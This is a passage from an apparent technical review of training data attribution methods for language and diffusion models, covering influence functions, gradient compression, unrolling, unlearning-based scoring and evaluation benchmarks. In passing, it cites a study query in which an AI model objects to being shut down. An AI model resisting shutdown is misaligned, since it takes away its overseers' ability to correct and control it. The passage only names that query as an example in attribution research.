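(1/N) ∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

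Here θˢ is the point where training stopped, and I is the table that adds λ equally to each direction. Damping shrinks the predictions, so with λ = 1 the predicted shift in the three-number example would fall from 1 to 0.5. Deng and colleagues report that the estimates' accuracy is sensitive to λ, which is hard to choose without retrained models to compare against.

The formula also assumes that the change to the training data is small. Removing one web page from hundreds of millions is a small change, but removing an author's collected works may not be. Finally, the formula assumes that the effect of removing a group of pages is the sum of the effects of removing each one. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that this follows directly from the straight-line approximation. The formula can therefore miss the combined effect of a group like the thousand pages on the moon's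 diameter, whose separate scores may add up to almost nothing.

### A different question from leave-one-out

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified five reasons why influence estimates for neural networks often fail to match retraining. First, a leave-one-out test starts again from the initial parameters, whereas the formula describes a shift from the trained parameters. Second, damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, and retraining does not. Third, if training stopped early, continuing it without the example mixes the effect of the removal with the effect of extra training. The other two reasons are errors from the linear approximation and from calculating the inverse inexactly. In the neural networks they tested, these two errors were much smaller than the other three effects.

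The researchers concluded that the damped formula gives a fairly accurate answer to another question. They called the quantity it estimates the proximal Bregman response function. To calculate it, one starts from the finished model and looks for the parameters that minimise:

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the finished model's prediction. For squared error, it is half the squared distance. The middle term rewards a worse fit to z, and the last term penalises moving the parameters. The objective therefore describes how the finished model would change if it were made to fit one document worse while its predictions on everything else stayed almost the same.

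For the three numbers, this gives the same 1.5 as retraining when there is no damping, because 3 is a true and unique minimum. For neural networks, the new function and retraining give different results. In a small image classifier, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the new function and only 0.01 with retraining from scratch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the function as a way around the original formula's poor performance in practice.

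Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that the new question is still useful, for instance for finding mislabelled examples, and that retraining isn't always the better standard, since the effect of extra training has nothing to do with the removed example. This is a good defence of influence functions for debugging, but it helps the novelist less, because she wants to know what the model would have been like if the developer had never used her book. A book that the model saw early may have changed what it learned from everything afterwards, and a calculation that holds the finished model's behaviour nearly fixed will miss this. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which uses the damped formula, acknowledges that the formula probably misses such large reorganisations during training.

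### Approximating the Hessian

Even the damped formula takes far too much computation to evaluate directly. The Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has about 49 billion billion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Every training document also needs its own gradient, which has as many entries as the model has parameters. A program can reduce the work without losing accuracy by multiplying the query gradient by the inverse Hessian first. It can then compare the result with each training gradient, so it does the hardest step only once per query.

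The crudest shortcut leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (10, 0) and document B has (0, 1). The dot products are 10 and 1, so A seems ten times as influential as B. Dividing by the curvatures gives 0.1 and 1, which reverses the order. Other documents strongly constrain the first parameter, so removing A would hardly change it.

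*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* kept the curvature and still handled models with up to 52 billion parameters. It used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which ignores interactions between layers so that each layer gets its own smaller Hessian. At each position in the text, a layer's gradient is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If the two lists vary independently, two small tables are enough to reconstruct the layer's Hessian. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the tables have 32 million entries, while the full Hessian has 256 trillion. Because the lists aren't independent in practice, EK-FAC takes only the main directions from the tables and measures the size of the gradients along each direction directly.

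Besides ignoring interactions between layers, the researchers left out the attention layers, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and could search only a fraction of the training data. They also had to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of queries. They could save time by searching only documents that shared distinctive words with the query, but this filter may discard relevant ones. For example, when the query was an assistant's objection to being shut down, the top-ranked sequences for the largest model shared few words with it.

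### Compressing the gradients

Random projection lets researchers calculate each training gradient once and store a shortened version. They multiply the gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which turns it into a much shorter list. With high probability, the dot products between the shortened gradients are nearly the same as those between the originals.

TRAK, which performed so badly among 19.6 million candidates, relies on this. It replaces the model with a linear approximation around the final parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression, a simple statistical model that here takes the gradients as inputs. It then compresses the gradients and applies an established leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. To reduce the noise from randomness in training, it averages the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, then sets small scores to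 zero.

The established formula includes a correction for the curvature that disappears with the removed example. In the three-number example, the equivalent correction changes the predicted shift from 1 to 1.5. Park and colleagues dropped the correction because it made little difference in their tests. Averaging has greater drawbacks, because training several copies of a very large model is hardly affordable and the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what one particular model does.

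For large layers, even the size of the table of random numbers becomes a problem. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million gradient entries, and condensing them to 4,096 numbers takes a table with about 65 billion entries. LoGra, or low-rank gradient projection, avoids this by separately condensing the list of the layer's inputs and the list of its output gradients. If each list shrinks to 64 numbers, the two tables have only 512,000 entries in total, and multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other still gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. According to Deng and colleagues, LoGra also approximates the curvature in much the same way as EK-FAC, but on the condensed lists. The method loses any influence or curvature outside the chosen directions.

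Chang and colleagues use an equivalent projection in their method, TrackStar, which stores up to 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million training passages. Before projecting, TrackStar divides each gradient entry by its typical size, so that a few parameters with consistently large gradients don't dominate. It then estimates the curvature from a mixture of training and test-query gradients, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length, because passages with unusually large gradients would otherwise rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

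These corrections help with ranking, but the resulting scores no longer estimate how much the loss would change. A passage with a large gradient may really have had a large effect, which the scaling hides. Because the calculation uses the test queries, a passage's score for one query can also depend on which other queries the researchers chose.

### Following the training run

Other methods follow the model through training, so they don't require it to have reached a minimum of the loss. TracIn takes the dot product of the query's gradient and a training document's gradient at several saved versions of the model, multiplies each by the step size, and adds up the results. Each term estimates how much a training step on that document lowered the query loss at that point in training.

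TracIn ignores what later steps do to this change. Suppose the three-number model trains on one number at a time with a step size of 0.1. Each step moves θ a tenth of the way towards the current number, so the effect of any earlier step shrinks to 90% of its size. After ten more steps about 35% of it remains, and after fifty about 0.5%, but TracIn would still count the whole effect.

A method called unrolling accounts for this fading by multiplying the original shift by (I − ηH) for every later step, where η is the step size and H is the Hessian at that step. The shift fades quickly in directions of high curvature and slowly in flat ones. An exact calculation needs the parameters from every step. When they wrote *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no exact calculation for a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

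SOURCE divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay the same within each. Six saved versions of the model were enough in the experiments, which required roughly six times the compute of an influence function with EK-FAC. With only one segment, SOURCE comes close to the damped influence formula, with λ equal to 1 divided by the step size times the number of steps. This gives the damping a clear meaning, since a shorter training run has a larger λ and leaves the parameters closer to where they started.

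SOURCE can also treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate stages. This would matter for the Han Kang paragraph if *The White Book* was in GPT-4o's pretraining data. An ordinary influence function would pool the data from both stages and assume that the final parameters are the best for all of it. SOURCE could estimate the effect of removing a book from pretraining and then follow that effect through fine-tuning. But the result is an average over possible orders of the data, and it ignores changes within each segment.

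*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates exactly how each training example influences the result of a single training run. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same data always produce the same model. After training, a program works backwards from the model's loss on a query through every training step to calculate how that loss depends on the weight of each example. One backward run scores all the training examples for one query, but it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

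*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation when there are many queries. The method feeds weighted combinations of queries into a limited number of backward runs and reconstructs each query's scores from the results. The scores are less accurate for queries whose pattern of influence is unlike any of the measured combinations.

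MAGIC is exact only for very small changes in the weights of training examples, so its predictions get worse as researchers remove more data. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in these weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures aren't smooth. One remedy is to start the attribution after the first few hundred steps, but this leaves the earliest data without scores.

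Long training runs can make the calculation fail. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters and found that the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, which is too large for an ordinary 32-bit number, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative kept the scores finite but didn't make them match retraining, although scores over short stretches of training did match. Even these accurate rankings of individual text blocks did not hold in runs with a different random seed, so a high score for a book may apply to only one training run.

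### Making the model forget its output

Unlearning-based methods work in the opposite direction, making a model forget the output and then checking which training items it has become worse at predicting. The influence formula suggests that this might work, because it gives the same number when the query and the training example are swapped, if both are measured by their loss. In the three-number example, a small step that raises the loss on the query, 5, moves the estimate down. This raises the loss on the 6 and lowers the losses on the 1 and the 2, in the ratio 6 to −4 to −2. Their influence scores, in the same order, are 2, −1.33 and −0.67, which have the same ratio. For a neural network, this symmetry requires small steps that take the curvature into account.

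Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, apply the idea to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. Their method, developed at Sony AI, makes a copy of the model and trains it further on the original data while pushing up its loss on the generated picture. The continued training helps the copy keep its general abilities. The process stops when the loss on the picture reaches about 95% of what an untrained model would have. For each training picture, the method then compares the loss L₁ in the original model with the loss L₂ in the copy:

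score = average of (L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁)

Dividing by the sum measures each change relative to how hard the picture already was. A rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09. The loss also depends heavily on the random noise the model has to remove, so the researchers use the same 100 combinations of noise level and noise pattern for both models and every picture.

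Unlearning the output avoids both the Hessian and a separate gradient for each training picture, but it requires a new copy of the model for every output, and each copy must process the entire training set. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't establish that a training picture caused the output. They rely on earlier experiments in which the effect of unlearning the output correlated with the effect of unlearning the training picture.

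Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train two copies of a language model for ten steps each, one to make the generated text more probable and the other to make it less probable. To protect what the model has learned, they make smaller updates to parameters that matter more to the training data. This adjustment stands in for the inverse Hessian but treats every parameter separately. A training passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses in the two copies. A passage that made the output less likely can therefore rank as high as one that made it more likely, and its author could receive credit for that output.

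## How well influence estimates find the right documents

Nobody has a list of the documents that led a large model to a particular output, so researchers can't check an influence estimate directly. They have four main substitutes, but on any of them a poor method can score well and a good one badly.

### Scoring without an answer key

One common check, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), measures how well a method predicts the losses of models trained on random parts of the data. As Ilyas and Engstrom describe it, the tester draws many random subsets, each leaving out perhaps 1% of the training examples, and trains a model on each. The tester then predicts each model's loss on a query by adding up the influence scores of the missing examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and true losses, averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the predicted and true losses are in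 the same order and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance.

Since only the order counts, a method can get a perfect score even if its predictions are the wrong size. The influence formula would score 1 on the single removals in the three-number example, although it predicts less than half of the true change from removing the 6. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues show that getting the order right and getting the sizes right require different calculations. To get the sizes right, a method should focus on the queries with the largest influences, whereas the LDS weights every query equally.

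Tests on random subsets also reveal little about documents that matter only as a group. If each subset leaves out 1% of the documents, both copies of a duplicated page will be missing from only about one subset in 10,000. A method that overlooks their joint effect will therefore score almost as well as one that detects it.

A more targeted check is to remove the documents that a method ranks highest for a query, retrain the model and measure how much worse it does on that query. If its performance hardly changes, the method may have chosen badly, or the model may have learned the same thing from the remaining documents. A large drop shows that the removed documents mattered as a group, but not which ones did. The model may also have become worse at everything, so the tester should compare the drop with the one caused by removing the same number of other documents.

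Testers can also invent facts, write documents that state them, and fine-tune a model on these documents. If the model then knows the facts, it must have learned them from those documents. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) presented an early test of this kind for language models. However, the model learns the invented facts at the very end of its training and from a small, tidy collection, so success on such a test may not carry over to what the model learned from millions of web pages.

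Filtered retraining tests an influence method on real data. The tester removes every document that has some property, trains a second model on the rest to confirm that the ability in question came from the removed documents, and checks whether the method ranks those documents highly. But the filter only catches the kinds of documents that the tester thought of. If the original model also learned from less obvious documents, a method that correctly finds them scores worse.

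### Invented facts, varied one property at a time

BM25 has beaten the gradient methods in some tests with facts and lost to them in others. The datasets differed in several ways at once, so no one could tell why. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which changes one property of the data at a time.

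The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of invented knowledge. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same value. The training documents describe the function in many styles, but none has the form of the test prompts, such as "The output of f2(67) is". In the other task, made-up rules sort objects into queues by one attribute, such as whether a vehicle has stalled. If N documents state a fact, a method's recall is the share of them that it ranks in its top N.

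TRAK's recall was about 0.9 when each function had one document, but below 0.1 when each had 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient method stayed below 0.35. Adding distractors (documents with the same form as the test prompts but about irrelevant functions) reduced TRAK's recall to zero, however many documents stated each fact, and also lowered EK-FAC's. On the sorting rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32. The number of different facts in the training set mattered much less.

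Recall depends only on the order in which a method ranks the documents, so low scores don't by themselves reduce it. When 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them would hardly change the model, so each may deserve a low score. But the other documents in the training set describe different functions, and removing one of those should matter even less, so a good method would still rank the 50 first.

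Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the methods score a document. Usually the score is an average over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The standard loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, that loss is −log p. The researchers calculated gradients from the negative log-odds instead, which are −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients point the same way but differ in length:

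∇(standard loss) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

The standard loss therefore shrinks a token's gradient to 1% if the model gives the token a probability of 99%, but only to 80% if the probability is 20%. A model that has learned a fact is confident about the tokens that state it, so those tokens contribute almost nothing to the score and incidental words dominate. The table shows the recall of the simplest method, the dot product of gradients, on functions with 50 documents each and distractors.

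| Tokens counted in each document | Standard loss | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| The ten with the highest scores | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Making both changes raised average recall across all the datasets for six methods, with gains ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the plain dot product. In one example from the sorting task, the new loss alone moved a correct document from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

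The best number of tokens was higher for the sorting rules than for the functions, and with real outputs the correct sources aren't known, so they can't be used to choose the number. To test whether the gains would hold elsewhere, the researchers used real facts from Wikipedia, removed the top-ranked documents and trained again. At the largest removal, taking out the documents TRAK chose now reduced accuracy by 40% instead of 8%, and taking out EK-FAC's reduced it by 46% instead of 30%. Nearly all of this came from the new loss, since choosing ten tokens changed the results by at most six points in either direction. The loss correction therefore seems to be an improvement, while the token selection may mainly suit short invented facts. All the invented facts had single-token answers, which are much simpler than a paragraph in Han Kang's style.

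### Training with and without a property

In a November 2026 study, Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen examined pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They used GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards but makes repeated training from scratch affordable. They chose four grammatical patterns, used a parser to find the sentences containing each one, and trained a second model without those sentences. For one pattern, the largest model preferred sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" to their ungrammatical counterparts in 86% of cases. Without the relevant training sentences, its accuracy dropped by 32 points to 54%, which is close to guessing.

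The researchers kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. Precision is the share of the top ten that had the property in question. These are the best results for the model with the most training data and for the facts:

| Property | Correct and incorrect version | Best precision |
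|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed texts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
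| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 26% |

Each method chose from about five million sentences, and usually very few of them were about a given fact, so even 26% is far better than chance. Most of the other sentences retrieved for the grammatical patterns were also relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself".

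The results for facts are harder to judge. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. A sentence about Paris alone can make the word "Paris" more probable, so it may have had a real influence. But 22% of the retrieved sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", had no proper verb, and most of these named one of the right places or people. The researchers attributed this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. Some sentences matched only the relation, such as "capital of", and named a different country or none.

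Filtering also failed to isolate most facts. Removing the sentences about a fact lowered accuracy by less than four points, and the model got only 52 facts in the mixed collection and 261 in Wikipedia right with those sentences and wrong without them. Removal sometimes improved the model's answers. After Warsaw was removed from the training data, the model correctly named Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, which it had previously got wrong.

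In real use, outputs don't come with incorrect counterparts. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for facts, questions and "there", but not for the other two patterns. K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method for grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and a plain comparison of gradients was the weakest throughout. The researchers ran each training only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

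### Why a word search often wins

BM25 gives the most weight to rare words that a document shares with the query. This works very well for finding facts about a named person or place, because most documents that state the fact contain the name. Even in the grammar tests, BM25 reached 100% precision for reflexive pronouns, because it could match the word "himself". It also did well throughout the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, where every invented function has a unique name.

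Akyürek and colleagues found the same with real facts. On the scale where ranking a correct sentence first scores 1, BM25 averaged 0.78, while the best gradient method, a tuned version of TracIn, averaged 0.62. TracIn scored lower even though it had the advantage of ranking only a short list of candidates that was certain to include the correct sentences.

The order reversed with invented entities that had four names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88, and almost all of TracIn's top ten were correct, compared with about half of BM25's. But the two tests differed in more than wording. Many of the real facts were probably in the model's pretraining data. When the model can already predict a fact, its loss is close to zero, and gradients from fine-tuning can't show where it learned the fact.

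Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *FASTTRACK*, isolated the effect of wording by keeping the same real facts and using a program to paraphrase each query. BM25's precision and recall both dropped by a wide margin. BM25 also doesn't distinguish documents that support a statement from documents that contradict it. For the claim that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, its second result gave the figure as 95 million. Their method uses a language model to judge whether each passage supports the claim. On F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25.

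FakeWiki, a benchmark from Microsoft, makes it even harder to find sources by matching their wording. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They added paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or change the facts that answer the test questions. They trained nine open models on all of these texts and asked each question in five ways. The table gives the share of answers for which a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

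| Form of the question | Best of eleven text searches | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect, or in several steps | 12.0% | 17.7% |

Most of the searches were modern ones that compare meaning as well as words, and the table gives the best search's result for each model and form of question. The ranker, which Li and colleagues trained on answers with known sources, did better than the best search in every row, but such training examples don't exist for most commercial models. The comparison included neither BM25 nor any gradient method, so it doesn't show which of them handles indirect questions better. FakeWiki also counts every anti-document as a wrong answer, although the models were trained on these too and may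 have learned from them.

### Supporting documents and influential ones

BM25 would return the same passages even if the model had never been trained on them, so it can't measure influence. If it beats a gradient method at finding supporting documents, the gradient method may be failing, or the model's output may have depended on other documents. A test that counts only supporting documents can't distinguish the two.

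Chang and colleagues therefore measured both. For about 5,400 facts, they searched the whole training set of their eight-billion-parameter model, then used the extra training step mentioned earlier to estimate how much each of the top ten passages raised the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability, in percentage points |
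|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The extra step favours gradient methods, however, because its effect is roughly proportional to the dot product of the two gradients, and TrackStar ranks passages by a refined version of this product. The step also measures what the finished model could still learn from a passage. If the model learned a fact from a page early in training, repeating that page may change little, even though it was the original source. Retraining without the passages would have been a stronger test, but it takes far too much compute for a model of this size.

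Some of TrackStar's apparent mistakes are plausible influences. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have known nothing about Shumye and guessed the city from his Ethiopian name. Other results look like errors, such as ranking a podcast about video games first for the city where Cadillac was founded. More of TrackStar's top passages supported the facts when the model was larger or trained for longer, which suggests that better models rely more on text that states the facts.

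A model can learn an invented fact only from the documents that support it, so finding those documents is a fair test of an attribution method. The low recall on the Controlled Attribution Benchmark is therefore a failure of the methods tested. For real facts, a method that finds few supporting documents may still have found the influential ones, and only retraining can show whether it did.

### Variation between training runs

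Retraining is an unreliable judge too, because the same data can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split a method's average squared error over many runs into two parts:

average of (prediction − result)² = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the result

A better method can reduce the first part, but the variance comes from the random starting parameters and the order of the data, so no method can predict it from the documents. Suppose removing a novel raises the loss on a paragraph by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The measured difference would typically reach twice its standard error only after about 800 runs with the novel and 800 without it.

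One response is to predict how the training data affect the distribution of outputs across training runs, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) do in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. A document can change this distribution without changing its average. For example, half the models trained without the document might give an answer a 90% probability and the other half 10%, while every model trained with it gives 50%. The researchers also showed that influence functions arise in this setting as a limit of unrolling the training steps, even if the loss has no single lowest point.

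Bayesian methods treat the trained model as one of many possible models. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) applies this view to influence scores and gives each score an uncertainty. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the approach to large language models. It checks whether the losses on a training document and on the query tend to rise and fall together across many slightly different versions of the trained model, which avoids inverting the Hessian.

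These approaches account for noise more explicitly, but like TRAK's averages, they describe what a training procedure tends to produce rather than what one particular model would have written.

### Near-exact predictions for a single run

MAGIC estimates influence on one particular model by fixing all the randomness in training, which removes the variance. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by leaving out random 1% portions of the training data. For a small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of each change almost exactly, while the other methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

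These results depend on favourable conditions. MAGIC needs smooth training and small removals. It also needs someone who can repeat the training exactly, which outsiders can't do for a commercial model. Every removal in the tests was also random, and a random 1% of the data is very different from all the books of one novelist, which resemble each other and may act as a group. Both language models in the tests were already pretrained, so the scores covered only the fine-tuning data.

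Attribution over a full training run from scratch has proved much harder. Lee and colleagues trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run, they found a correlation with retraining of only 0.17 to 0.22, even with the derivative limited. The test was small, and this result was not distinguishable from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. In the smaller model, it fell to −0.08 over 400 steps, although those tests also used smaller batches of text.

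The rankings of individual blocks of text barely correlated (−0.01 to 0.09) between runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The patterns for kinds of text were much more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic such as 88 × 2 = 176 appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks more than twice as often as their share of the data would predict. They were equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, so blocks of the same kind often had opposite effects on the model.

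Lee and colleagues then removed one kind of text at a time while the model was learning to solve two-step problems. The model solved none of 200 test problems without the worked examples, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Some of this effect may come from the format that the worked examples shared with the test.

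## Removing a source and generating again

Removal tests take much less computation if researchers design the model for such tests from the start. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) built image generators from which they could delete any source completely without retraining. A source could be one image, all pictures of one person or all works of one artist. They found that removing a single source changed the generated pictures less as the training set grew, an effect they call attribution decay.

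### Switching off part of a model

Their design, a diffusion ensemble, consists of small diffusion models that train separately on overlapping parts of the data. To generate a picture, the ensemble starts from random noise. At each step, every component predicts the noise in the current picture, and the ensemble uses the average of these predictions. To find out what the ensemble would have produced without a certain artist's work, the researchers switch off every component that trained on it and generate again from the same random noise.

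The difficulty is to delete one artist without deleting others. If each component trained on its own separate set of artists, switching it off would remove all of them. Dai and Gifford instead give every unit a code that determines which components train on it. Four components, A to D, are enough for six units:

| Unit | Components that train on it | Components left after its removal |
|---|---|---|
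| 1 | A, B | C, D |
| 2 | A, C | B, D |
| 3 | A, D | B, C |
| 4 | B, C | A, D |
| 5 | B, D | A, C |
| 6 | C, D | A, B |

Removing unit 1 switches off components A and B. Units 2 and 4 still have C, units 3 and 5 still have D, and unit 6 still has both. In any code where every unit has the same number of components and no two units have the same set, removing one unit leaves every other unit with at least one component. Unit 2, for example, could disappear along with unit 1 only if its two components were also A and B, and then the two units would have the same set.

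The number of possible codes grows quickly with the number of components. If each unit trains half of the components, four components allow 6 codes and 22 allow 705,432. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), the earlier version of the study, used 22 or 24 components for its main experiments. One of its training sets had 162,770 photographs of 8,192 celebrities, so testing every celebrity by retraining would have required 8,193 models. Generating all the alternatives to a single picture can still take a few days when there are 50,000 units.

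The surviving components are the same ones that helped make the original picture, so the test avoids the randomness of a new training run. But it switches off half of the components, which also removes some of the influence of other units. In the small example, removing unit 1 leaves unit 2 with one component instead of two. If the picture stays the same, the removed unit wasn't needed, but if it changes, the lost influence of other units may be partly responsible.

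### How far one removal can move a picture

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford remove every unit in turn and record the largest change. They call this the counterfactual radius:

R(y) = largest distance between y and y′ᵢ, over all units i

Here y is the original picture and y′ᵢ is the picture generated without unit i. If the radius is close to zero, removing any single source would have left the picture almost unchanged.

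The researchers measured the distance between two pictures in two main ways. The geometric distance compares their colour values pixel by pixel. The semantic distance compares lists of numbers produced by OpenCLIP, a neural network that gives similar lists to pictures with similar content.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, which included handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and artworks. For each ensemble they averaged the radius over 25 to 100 pictures and then fitted a power law:

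average R ≈ c × N^(−a)

N is the number of training images, and c and a are constants. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in training data divides the radius by the same factor. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for geometric distance and 0.59 for semantic distance, so training set size accounted for considerably more of the variation in pixels than in content. In the 2024 version, the trend was not statistically significant for two of five distance measures. The 2026 study reports a significant decline on all four of its measures.

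The decline also appeared when the researchers looked separately at single images (16 ensembles), people (six) and artists (two). The evidence is thinnest for artists, since it comes from one ensemble trained on 1,336 works and another trained on 50,000. The works came from different collections, and the smaller one was limited to faces, so the kind of art may explain some of the difference.

The radius fell as the dataset grew even when each removal took out the same share of the data, so the decay can't be due only to one image being a smaller part of a larger set. Dai and Gifford tested this by dividing the handwritten digits into 96 units at every dataset size, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data, or roughly three images out of 256 and 85 out of 8,192. The radius also fell when training used each image equally often, and when the models generated pictures from text prompts.

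A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when pixels can take a continuous range of values, so the researchers also trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, only 14 (0.4%) stayed identical whichever unit the researchers removed. According to the 2024 version, these units were 190 groups of about 316 images each. The share was this low even though the setup made an unchanged picture more likely. Each of the 20 components was trained on only a tenth of the data, so removing a unit switched off just two of them.

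### When the closest picture is not the cause

The simplest way to attribute a generated picture is to find the training image that most resembles it. If that image was responsible, then removing it should give a picture with a different closest match. Dai and Gifford use this to calculate a false attribution rate:

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

The first number, p₁, is how often the closest match stays the same after the credited unit is removed. The second, p₂, is how often it stays the same after a different unit, chosen at random, is removed. If the match stays the same 60 out of 100 times in the first case and 80 out of 100 in the second, the rate is 60/80, or 75%. Dividing by p₂ corrects for changes that have nothing to do with the credited unit, such as those caused by switching off half of the components. The correction assumes that these changes are independent of whether the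 attribution was right.

One picture generated by the ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks most closely matched *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the ensemble produced a substantially different picture. One picture generated by the ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but removing all of Jones's works left it largely unchanged.

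The false attribution rate was higher in ensembles trained on more data. To rule out differences between collections as the cause, the researchers trained further series of ensembles on growing sets of digits and of clothing pictures, and estimated each rate from 1,024 generated pictures. The rate rose with almost every increase in training data for both, though at different speeds. Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for the picture-licensing trade, says the rate rises towards 1.0, and that the closest match is almost never the cause once a model has trained on tens of thousands of images. This may be because, as in the 2024 experiments, removing the closest match from a large training set changes the picture about as much as removing any other unit, which makes p₁ and p₂ nearly equal.

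These rates apply to nearest-image matching, not to influence functions or other estimates. Judging a method by whether it picks similar images can also make a poor method seem accurate. In a test with 384 digits, Dai and Gifford compared exact removal with a faster linear approximation of it. They checked how often the eight units with the largest effect included at least one of the eight most similar images. This happened for 838 of 1,024 generated pictures with the approximation, but for only 272 with exact removal.

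### Averaging and shared noise

Averaging many models could itself cause the decay. A quirk that one of the 22 models learned from a single picture has little effect on their average, so an ensemble may depend less on individual sources than an ordinary generator does.

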